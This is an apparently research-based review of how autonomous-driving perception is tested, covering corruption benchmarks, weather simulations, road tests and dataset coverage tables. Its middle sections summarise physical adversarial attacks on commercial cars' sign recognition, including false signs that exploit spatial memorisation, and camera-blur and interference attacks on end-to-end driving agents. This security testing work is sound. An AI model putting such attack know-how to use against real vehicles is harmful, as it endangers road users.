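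Berghoff and colleagues counted an image as correct only if their traffic sign classifier got it right across a whole range of changes, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees. This measure, similar to robust accuracy, is stricter than an average, because an image misread at just one of 20 angles adds nothing to the score. The classifiers scored 94.7% when the image was shifted and 93.0% when it was rescaled, but 85.5% when it was both shifted and rescaled. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the combined score would be about 88%, so testing each change alone can overstate robustness. The classifiers were also much less robust to separate brightness changes in parts of an image, such as a shadow across a sign, than to a brightness change in the whole image.

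### The first corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, at five severities each. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For network $f$ and corruption $c$, with error rate $E_{s,c}$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

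On clean images, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, a little over half of AlexNet's 43.5%. On corrupted images, its errors averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, ranging from 57% for brightness changes to 89% for a blur like frosted glass. Only part of the improvement on clean images carried over to corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each network's clean error to isolate the effect of corruption, and found almost no improvement.

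Michaelis and colleagues tested object detectors on the same 15 corruptions. Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs, and 50% on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. On Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects, its score fell from 36.4 to 12.2, about a third of the clean score. Its clean scores on COCO and Cityscapes were almost the same, so they did not predict this difference.

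The COCO results also show that relative performance can be misleading. A larger image-encoding network raised the clean score of Faster R-CNN from 36.3 to 41.3 and its relative performance from 50% to 57%. The best detector in the comparison reached 65%. All three detectors lost about 18 points to corruption, so relative performance rose only because the clean score did.

According to Michaelis and colleagues, detectors that did better on the synthetic corruptions also did better in natural rain, snow and fog. This supports using synthetic corruptions to compare detectors, but it doesn't show that a detector will score the same in synthetic fog as in real fog.

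### Cameras, lidar and both together

These early benchmarks used single images. Current ones also test detectors that combine cameras with lidar, which makes weather harder to simulate because its effects on both sensors have to be consistent. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes one such set-up (BEV is the bird's-eye view in which these detectors merge their data). Simulated fog blurs the camera images and removes lidar points depending on their distance. Rain removes points at random and shifts others slightly, snow adds false points, and night affects only the cameras. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) also tests misalignment in space and time, where each sensor works but their data no longer match.

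Detectors that fuse camera and lidar data often depend more on one sensor than the other. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), every detector tested had been trained only on clean data, and each lost more accuracy when the lidar data were corrupted than when the camera images were. The newer detector presented in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept at least 99% of its clean score when simulated faults thinned the lidar points, cut out regions or added interference from other lidars. Snow degrades both sensors, which leaves each less able to compensate for the other, and there it scored 1.9 points below an older fused detector that it beat on most other corruptions.

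Published scores are difficult to compare. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that studies differ in how they produce the corruptions, which severities they use, which trained versions they test and how they calculate the score. Even results on the same benchmark can cover different corruptions. *MambaFusion* counts 20 corruption types in nuScenes-C, the corrupted version of a large multi-camera driving dataset, while *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* averages over 27. Someone choosing between two detectors should therefore run both on the same corrupted data.

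### Stop signs in simulated weather

A detector that eventually recognises a stop sign may still do so too late for the car to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured the distance at which recognition became reliable. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five detectors trained on COCO processed the camera images, and the researchers averaged their confidence that the sign was there. They calculated the stopping distance in metres as

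$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v\,r}{3.6} + \frac{v^2}{250\,f},$$

where $v$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction coefficient of the road. For dry asphalt they used 25.55 m. To pass, the average confidence had to reach 0.75 before that point and stay there.

The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Another 1,056 added harsher weather and more obstacles. Many runs passed. As fog thickened, confidence fell at every level of obstruction, and results varied most in dense fog at night. The researchers describe eight failures in detail:

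| Scene | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Night, heavy rain, ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Day, heavy rain, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, cloud, rain and fog, ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, extreme rain, fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |
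| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Sun ahead, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Dense fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

With the ambulance in the way, recognition came 12 m too late even on a clear day, and bad weather delayed it by only another one to three metres. The detectors recognised the altered sign about as late in clear light as in sun glare. However, the simulation may not have produced glare, because it placed the sun ten degrees below the horizon, a setting that the study elsewhere treats as night. The clearest evidence that fog impairs recognition comes from the altered sign, where confidence at the stopping distance fell from 0.40 in clear weather to 0.02 in dense fog.

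The rain results probably look better than they should. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance for every scenario, but their formula gives 50.7 m on wet asphalt with a one-second reaction time. A car in heavy rain would need to recognise the sign about twice as far away as the test required.

Confidence also didn't always rise as the car came closer. In the rainy night scene, it climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 m, then fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m. A similar drop occurred when a person drove a real car towards a stop sign at 10 mph while someone else partly blocked the sign. Confidence was above 0.75 from about 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. In a second drive, at 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was too close to stop comfortably. These two drives support the findings about obstruction,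 but they don't test the simulated weather, which CARLA simplifies. CARLA's cameras also stay sharp at speeds where a real image would blur.

### Flicker and lost warning time

A score that treats every frame separately doesn't show whether missed detections are scattered or consecutive. If a detector finds a cyclist in 27 of 30 successive frames, its recall is 90% either way. Tracking software may bridge a gap of one frame more easily than a gap of three, but scattered gaps make the cyclist appear and disappear more often in the detector's output.

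Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a measure for this kind of instability. For $m$ sequences of $n$ slightly different images, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes:

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m \times (n-1)},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of changes in sequence $i$. The measure needs no labels, but a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score. Testers should therefore report it together with accuracy.

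Driving video with controlled corruption lets testers measure how recognition degrades in realistic scenes. For *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) recorded ten 4.3-second clips in Michigan and made 600 altered copies, using 12 corruption types at five severities. Every altered frame aligns with a clean one pixel for pixel, so a tester can run a detector on both and see exactly when its output changes. The dataset contains no object boxes, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in both versions, the comparison shows no change. All ten clips come from two days in April and contain no natural snow, rain or fog.

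Aher gives each clip a sensor-health value, which is calculated from the severity setting and falls steadily as severity rises. A baseline network estimated this value poorly from the images, with a correlation of 0.34 between its estimates and the true values. The correlation was high for underexposure (0.77) but slightly negative for sensor noise (−0.16). The health value can't replace a detection test because it doesn't depend on whether any detector still works.

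For systems that predict collisions, timing matters as much as accuracy. Wang, Wang and Lai (2026), in *SECURE*, tested CRASH, a network that estimates the probability of an accident at each frame of a dashcam video. With strong added noise, its average precision on one dataset fell from 67.2 to 63.4. On another, precision barely changed, from 99.5 to 99.2, but the average warning time fell from 4.55 to 3.97 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 8 m in the lost 0.6 seconds.

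When Wang and colleagues added noise to some of the network's parameters, precision on the first dataset fell to 44.7 while the average warning time rose slightly. A longer warning time isn't necessarily an improvement, because a network that raises the alarm too readily will also raise it early. Neither test reproduces a specific camera fault. The researchers added the input noise to numerical features that other software had extracted from the frames, so its strength doesn't correspond to any amount of grain in the image.

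### From recorded data to a moving car

In all these tests, the network's output had no effect on the next camera image. On the road, a steering error moves the car and changes the images that follow. A closed-loop test includes this feedback. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compared tests with and without this feedback, using 72 camera and lidar perturbations and a Volkswagen Passat. It tested a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, and a modular lidar system that groups points into obstacles by geometry, without a neural network.

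The researchers first altered a 128-second recording and measured how much each system's output changed. In the road tests, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h along a street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. They started at the highest severity and lowered it only after a failure.

Low average error offline didn't guarantee stable steering. Pixelated images produced a mean squared steering error of at most 0.39 at any severity, but at the highest severity the car oversteered 72% of the way through the route. Simulated raindrops produced an error of up to 1.88, yet the car finished. Completing the route didn't guarantee stable steering either. With histogram equalisation, an automatic contrast adjustment, the car finished, but its steering commands changed more from one to the next than under any other perturbation.

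Averaging errors over frames hides their direction and location, which both matter in a closed loop. Errors that alternate between left and right may largely cancel, while smaller errors in one direction push the car steadily towards the kerb. The same error also does more harm beside a parked car than on an empty stretch. In the road tests, failures clustered at particular points on the route.

The lidar system showed the same mismatch between offline detection and driving performance. Randomly removing lidar points reduced its offline detections by about a quarter, but the car completed every run. One kind of added noise reduced detections by only about 6%, yet a run with that noise ended in a collision after 10% of the route. In successful runs, the system detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of cases on average, but during the drives its detections briefly disappeared and returned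 from frame to frame. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path.

The researchers ranked the tested combinations of perturbation and severity twice, once by offline error and once by failure rate on the road. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.56 for the camera network and 0.40 for the lidar system. None of the camera network's five worst combinations offline were among its five worst on the road.

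The correlations are stronger evidence than that last comparison. There were 119 road runs, roughly one per combination tested, so most failure rates could only be zero or one, and many combinations must have tied for worst. Chance differences between single runs would also weaken the measured correlations. Even so, offline test results are a poor reason to leave a perturbation out of road testing.

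Road tests can include only disturbances that software can add to each image or lidar scan before the next one arrives. Simulated fog took 288 milliseconds per camera image, against a limit of 33, so the researchers never road-tested the camera network with it. Detailed physical models of lidar snow took up to about 36 seconds per scan. The researchers replaced such models with faster ones that delete each lidar point with a probability that grows with its distance.

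The choice of fog model can change the result considerably. On the same recording, the lidar system kept 95% of its detections with one detailed model, 88% with another and 77% with the fast version, averaged over the severities. All three results are labelled "fog", and only measurements in real fog could show which is closest to reality.

In drives under natural conditions, the camera network completed all three normal runs, but only one of three on a wet road and none of the nine with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or low sun. It had finished its route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, but all three drives with real drops failed before reaching two-thirds of a longer route. The routes differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

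## Testing recognition against deliberately altered signs

Corruption tests measure how often a system fails when its input is randomly disturbed. In tests with deliberately altered signs, researchers instead look for an alteration that makes the system fail. Finding one shows that at least one physical object makes the system misread a sign in the conditions tested, but not how often drivers will meet such an object. Failing to find one doesn't show that the system is safe, because a different search might have succeeded.

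An attacker may want to hide a real sign, make the car detect a sign that isn't there, or make it read one sign as another. In a white-box test, the tester knows the network's structure and parameters. Manufacturers usually keep these secret, so most tests on production cars are black-box tests. The tester designs the altered sign using a substitute network, then checks whether it also works on the car.

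Attacks designed to fool one detector often fail against others. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted false stop signs from an older attack called SIB into photographs, in 1,000 test cases. The detector SIB was designed to fool reported a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, while seven other detectors did so in only 0.5% to 20.4%.

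A wrong answer from the car's network (a model-level failure) doesn't always lead to a wrong output or action by the whole vehicle (a system-level failure), because the car sees a sign many times as it approaches and its software combines those sightings. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder, but carefully made adversarial examples still deceive the detector.

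### The first stickers and printed signs

Researchers first disagreed about whether a printed sign altered to fool a detector would keep fooling it as a car approached. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that it would not, because each altered pattern works only within a small range of distances. They altered pictures of stop signs to defeat a detector called YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At 0.5 m, the most effective attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 m, YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

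The other results were less clear. With prints designed to fool a sign classifier, one attack was stronger at the greater distance, cutting the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. None of these attacks was designed to work across a range of distances.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier they had built misread it. The classifier gave the sign the label they had chosen in all laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. These were white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the classifier's internals, and the networks were modest. A second classifier, trained on German signs, scored 95.7% on GTSRB, below the human average. The classifiers received images already cropped to the sign, so they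 didn't have to find it in the scene.

According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's group showed in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the altered stop signs it tested did not fool the leading detectors. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry did fool two standard detectors, including with physical objects, but they needed large perturbations.

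In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered traffic signs and also made false signs out of logos and blank discs. They drove towards two printed samples of each type at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and ran their own recognition software on every fifth video frame. In the frames where it detected a sign, the software read the altered traffic signs as the intended false class 95.7% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the blank discs and 56.6% for the logos.

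Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) ran the first test on a production car, described in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. On a test track, they drove past printed speed limit signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded what the car reported. About 40% of the altered signs fooled it, and did so on almost every lap. However, the 40% applies only to their best candidates, a small selection printed from about 1,500 designs because they had worked well against another classifier.

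The figure also depends on what the researchers counted as a successful attack. They counted an attack as successful if the recognition system froze for about a minute, but as failed if the car ignored the altered sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign can be a sensible response. A tester who cares about missed speed limits would count the ignored signs as failures of the car.

### Tests on four commercial cars

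*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025) tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. The researchers used four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

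The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with three published attacks. They used SIB, RP2 (a later version of the method by Eykholt and colleagues) and FTE, whose designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. They prepared each attack on two substitute detectors, then tested all 30 combinations of the five functions, three attacks and two substitutes three times each.

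All tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign, because these cars display a new limit only then. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other networks.

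| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against stop sign recognition in the car that supported both sign types. The attack with the best published transfer rate between research networks never worked, while the one with the worst rate worked every time against this function. These rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on a car.

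With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail every run in one case out of eight. The three runs also reused the same printed sign in similar light, so they are better evidence that a result is repeatable than of how widely it applies. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

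### Spatial memorisation

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues showed an unaltered sign to each stationary car for one or three seconds and then hid it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving the car past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

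A car with this design needs to recognise a sign only once. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. Suppose there are $m$ such moments, and the results at different moments are independent. If $h_j$ is the chance that the attack hides the sign at moment $j$, and $a_j$ the chance that the car detects a false sign at that moment, then

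$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j).$$

In an invented example, a system tries to detect a sign at 20 independent moments. An attack that hides a real sign with 90% probability at each moment has only a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, probability of hiding it at all 20. A false sign that the network detects with just 10% probability at each moment has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, probability of being detected at least once. A tester who looked only at the average over frames would judge the first attack strong and the second weak.

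Both results assume independence, but successive video frames aren't independent. If the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. This makes hiding easier and appearing harder than calculated. In the extreme case, all 20 moments have the same outcome, and the probabilities return to 90% for hiding and 10% for appearing. If the 20 moments behave like four independent groups, hiding succeeds about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$) and appearing about 34%.

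The number of moments is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate it as

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t},$$

where $d$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to store a detection. Their experiment shows only that one second is long enough. For a car that approaches from 30 m at 30 mph (48 km/h), $m$ is about 2 if $t$ is one second and about 45 if $t$ is 0.05 seconds. An attack with a 90% chance at each moment would then hide the sign about 79% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

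The researchers estimated how well published attacks would work against a car that memorises signs, averaging over this range of times and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph. Even with full access to the network, the RP2 attack's success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to an estimated 6.6% at the system level. RP2 hid the stop sign in every frame beyond 25 m, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, where the car would have recognised and stored it. The SIB attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to an estimated 45.1%. When SIB's designers used their method to make false signs instead, the estimated system-level success rate was 87.6%.

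Speed matters for the same reason. A car 50 m from a sign takes 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. The slow tests on the car park roof therefore gave the cars more chances to recognise each sign than they would have in traffic, and attacks that failed there might work at normal speed.

Spatial memorisation can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the function that failed belonged to a car that has it. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitutes probably matter as well.

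### False signs from image generators

The tests on four cars covered only attacks that hide signs. Ma and colleagues tested the opposite, using an image generator to produce pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising but that detectors classify as traffic signs. In outdoor recordings at various distances and angles, in sun, cloud and darkness, a detector detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames. For false stop signs at night, the share was 47.8%.

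The researchers then drove two commercial cars past printed versions of the attack, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the car's memory of the sign between runs. One car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false warning of children crossing, with an overall success rate of 97%. Memorisation would be expected to produce a high success rate, but the result doesn't isolate its effect, because the attack also transferred much better between networks. Two cars and two sign types are a small sample, and two of the researchers had worked on the earlier commercial tests.

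Detecting a sign in a generated image is an error only if people don't see one there. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated images contained a real sign of the type in question, compared with 90% for genuine signs. For some viewers, the car's detection would not have been obviously wrong. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so many of them would probably look odd at the roadside.

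Ma and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA. The simulated car stopped unnecessarily for the new false stop sign in all ten runs, but never stopped for the older ones they tried. They attribute the difference to how far away the signs can be recognised. In outdoor recordings, a detector recognised the new sign from as far as 30 m but SIB's only from about 15 m, which leaves little time to affect the car's decision.

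### Attacks on end-to-end driving agents

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1,130 m route. They altered the camera images instead of the signs. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint patterns that detectors mistake for objects. The other sensors, including lidar, worked normally.

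The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. Its score fell to 0.13 when every image was blurred, and to 36 when only every eleventh image was blurred, about twice a second. Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5 under continuous blur, but only to 70 under intermittent blur.

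These results show that an attack on the cameras alone can cause crashes, even when the system also has lidar. They are much weaker evidence about which attacks are worst, because Sahu and colleagues give one score per setting on a single route, and one collision with a vehicle reduces a perfect score to 60. Some results are also unexpected. Transfuser still scored 100 with strong interference on every fourth image, but only 21.6 with the same interference on every eleventh. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the interference tests, but scored lower without an attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Repeated runs on several routes would show how much of this is due to chance.

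### A practical threat or a probe of the network

In 2017, Lu and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical effect if nobody could make altered signs that work from most viewing positions. They added that such signs, if they could be made, should reveal a good deal about how networks represent patterns. Such signs now exist, so adversarial examples can no longer be dismissed in general as a curiosity, but their practical importance still depends on the type of attack and the car.

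Attacks that hide signs seem to pose a limited threat to current cars. The published methods failed against four of the five functions tested, and someone who wants to hide a stop sign can simply cover it. Still, the low test speed and the attacks' success against the fifth function are reasons not to dismiss the threat. False signs are a more serious concern because a single detection may be enough and the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign. The harm depends on how the car responds. A false speed limit on the dashboard may only confuse the driver, but a car that brakes for it on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

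As a probe, an altered sign can show that a network relies on different features from those people use. Ma and colleagues generated false stop signs that lacked one or more features of a real one, then measured how often a detector and 100 people recognised them as stop signs:

| Missing feature | Shape | Colour | Text | Pattern | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by the detector | 62% | 69% | 82% | 71% | 54% |
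| Recognised by people | 35% | 28% | 19% | 37% | 16% |

Removing the text affected the detector least, but it affected people more than removing any other single feature. The detector seems to depend more on shape and colour. It also accepted over half of the images that lacked all four features, so it must respond to something else as well, perhaps the kind of hidden pattern that Ilyas and colleagues found in CIFAR-10. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three images for each variant.

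This use of altered signs works best for someone with access to the network. Wang and colleagues could not determine why one car's stop sign function was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that it may use an older network. They reported the result to the manufacturer, which can run the same printed signs through its own software and see at which stage the stop sign disappears.

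## Checking a driving dataset for missing situations and wrong labels

Corruption tests and altered signs can't show how a network responds to a tram crossing if nobody recorded one, and every test score is misleading if the labels behind it are wrong. The definition of completeness in ISO/PAS 8800 covers both problems but is too broad to check directly. A developer can split it into five questions:

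- Does the list of classes include everything the car has to tell apart?
- Do the data span the full range of each condition in the ODD?
- Do they contain the combinations of those conditions?
- Are there enough separate examples of each?
- Are the labels correct?

### From an ODD description to a coverage table

The first step is to turn a description such as "urban roads, all year, up to 50 km/h" into a list of factors, each with a few values. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, did this for lorries and trams in Darmstadt, Germany. They used a model that divides the surroundings into six layers: the road network with its signs and signals, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. They added the recording vehicle, because a camera high on a lorry films the same street from a different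 angle than one on a car, and the scenarios in which all these elements interact.

The next step is to find out what the existing data contain. Dataset makers seldom state how many roundabouts they drove through, but many publish the vehicle's position. Kroth and colleagues looked up the recorded positions from two datasets in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The car dataset nuScenes contained four roundabouts, three in Boston and one in Singapore. TruckScenes, recorded from a lorry in Bavaria, contained ten. A similar query found 33 roundabouts open to lorries and 49 tram crossings within 10 km of central Darmstadt, so the researchers could plan recording drives to specific places.

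A map can't fill in every row of the table. It doesn't show how other drivers behaved or where roadworks stood that day, and past weather data comes from meteorological models that may not match the conditions the vehicle drove in. People or software have to find this information in the recordings.

The result is a table with one cell for each value, or combination of values, that the ODD requires. If $L$ is the list of required cells and $n_c$ the number of separate examples in cell $c$, the coverage at a minimum of $k$ examples is

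$$C_k = \frac{\text{number of cells in } L \text{ with } n_c \ge k}{\text{number of cells in } L}.$$

Here is part of such a table, with invented numbers. Each entry counts encounters with a different road user:

| Light | Car | Cyclist | Child on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,400 | 610 | 85 |
| Low sun | 720 | 41 | 6 |
| Night, street lighting | 2,100 | 38 | 3 |
| Night, no lighting | 260 | 4 | 0 |

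Eleven of the twelve cells contain at least one encounter, so coverage is 92% when $k$, the minimum number of examples per cell, is 1. Coverage falls to 67% at $k = 20$ and to 50% at $k = 50$, although the table holds more than 13,000 encounters. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless $k$ is reported with it.

The counts have to refer to encounters, because thirty frames of one cyclist are nearly identical. Abbaspour and colleagues note that companies commonly specify a minimum number of unique objects, traffic lights and signs, along with attributes such as whether the object is partly hidden. The companies also specify how much data to collect in each country, kind of weather, light and road environment. Training and test data need separate tables, since a situation that occurs only in the training set remains untested.

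### What pairwise coverage misses

The table grows quickly as factors are added. Suppose an ODD has the following six factors, again invented:

| Factor | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5 | clear, rain, fog |
| Light | 4 | day, low sun, unlit night |
| Road layout | 6 | junction, roundabout, roadworks |
| Road user | 8 | car, cyclist, child |
| Movement | 5 | oncoming, crossing from the left |
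| Visibility of the road user | 3 | clear view, partly hidden, mostly hidden |

There are 5 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 14,400 full combinations, far too many to fill with real recordings. A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every value of one factor to occur at least once with every value of each other factor. The number of pairs is the sum of the products of the factor sizes, taken two at a time:

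$$5\cdot4 + 5\cdot6 + 5\cdot8 + \dots + 5\cdot3 = 393.$$

Each scene has one value for each factor, so it covers 15 pairs of values. The two largest factors form 48 pairs, and a scene can cover only one of these, so at least 48 scenes are needed. A well-planned set of slightly more than 48 scenes might be enough to fill all 393 cells at least once.

Such a set can still omit dangerous situations. It might show a child in low sun in one scene, a mostly hidden child at night in another, and a mostly hidden lorry in low sun in a third. These scenes include every pair of the values "child", "mostly hidden" and "low sun", but none shows a mostly hidden child in low sun. The six factors form 2,609 combinations of three values, and one scene covers 20 of them. Forty-eight scenes can therefore cover at most 960, or 37%. Covering them all would take at least 240 scenes, because the three factors with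 the most values form 8 × 6 × 5 combinations, and each needs its own scene.

A sensible plan covers every pair of conditions at minimum and adds combinations of three or more where there is reason to expect trouble. In the stop sign simulations described earlier, for example, the detectors were far less confident about an altered sign in dense fog and low sun than in clear weather. The plan can also drop cells that can't occur, such as low sun under a fully overcast sky. Dropping that pair removes 720 full combinations. Each removal needs a written reason, because deleting a cell that is merely hard to fill raises the coverage figure without adding any data.

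Counting pairs cannot reveal a factor that is missing from the list. Suppose the recordings cover all 393 pairs, but all were made with a clean lens. Adding lens condition as a seventh factor with four values creates 124 new pairs, of which the data contain only the 31 with a clean lens. Coverage drops from 100% to 424 out of 517, or 82%, although the data haven't changed. Statistical methods can estimate how many situation types remain unseen, but only among types that the labels distinguish. New factors have to come from outside the table, such as from accident records, people who know the area, or failures on the road.

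### Filling in the table automatically

Each recording has to be assigned to its cells. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for conflicts between road users without having people watch every drive. Its list of conflicts comes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The SHRP2 taxonomy contains 95 conflict types, such as turning across another vehicle's path or swerving around an object and hitting a car ahead. Because the list is based on observed human driving, it includes situations that an engineer might forget, but it may lack conflicts that only automated cars cause.

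Software first cuts the camera footage into scenes of about ten seconds wherever other sensor data, such as signs of hard braking, indicate an interesting event. People then mark which conflicts occur in a small share of the scenes. The researchers fine-tune a vision-language model on those answers and use it to label many more scenes, with a yes or no for each conflict. Finally, they train a small network, SCOUT, to reproduce the model's labels from numerical features that the car's perception software has already computed. SCOUT needs little compute because it doesn't process the images again.

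Yildiz and colleagues report high accuracy, but they acknowledge that SCOUT depends on the quality of the vision-language model's labels. It also depends on the perception software. If a detector's features contain no trace of a child behind a parked van, SCOUT will probably miss the conflict too. The coverage table would then be least reliable for the situations the car handles worst.

Even weather is harder to label automatically than it seems. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, had vision-language models tag 800 frames from a dataset recorded in northern Europe, with 100 frames for each combination of four weather types and day or night. The model Qwen3-VL-8B gave the following shares of correct answers:

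| Weather in the dataset's labels | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

A coverage table built from these tags would show nine frames of light fog at night, although the dataset has 100. It would also show too much snow, because the model tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snowy. In 47 of those 53 it also reported a snow-covered road, so the disagreement with the labellers may come from different definitions of "snow". The tagging instructions should state whether the word means falling snow or snow on the ground. These models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. A developer should still check a sample of tags by hand in every cell, because accuracy in one cell can be as low as 9% even when the average is good.

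### What the main public datasets contain

The sizes of public datasets are hard to compare because sources count very different things. The table gives each size in its source's units.

| Dataset | Size | Places | Sensors | Labelled classes | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 7,481 labelled images | Karlsruhe area | Cameras, lidar | 8, including a catch-all class | Regions with unlabelled objects |
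| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 23 | Only four roundabouts |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | About 1,700 hours | 25 countries in Europe and the US | 7 cameras, 1 lidar, 10 radars | None when Kroth and colleagues compared it | No labels for counting rare objects |
| GTSRB (signs) | 51,840 cropped images | Germany | Camera | 43 | No night driving; rare signs removed |
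| Worldwide sign set by Zhao and colleagues | Over a million cropped images | Worldwide | Camera | 454 | Few images in some categories |

The NVIDIA dataset covers by far the most places of the three general driving datasets, but it has no object classes, so nobody can look up how many cyclists or wheelchair users it contains. A developer could use it to search for missing situations but would then have to pay for the labels. A dataset with many classes can still cover rare objects poorly, because some classes may have only a handful of examples.

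The Waymo Open Dataset, from a few American cities, is a general benchmark for perception. Waymo's newer WOD-E2E is for evaluating end-to-end systems and contains segments that Waymo selected for their rare, difficult situations. This makes it useful for finding failures but unsuitable for estimating how often a car will meet such situations.

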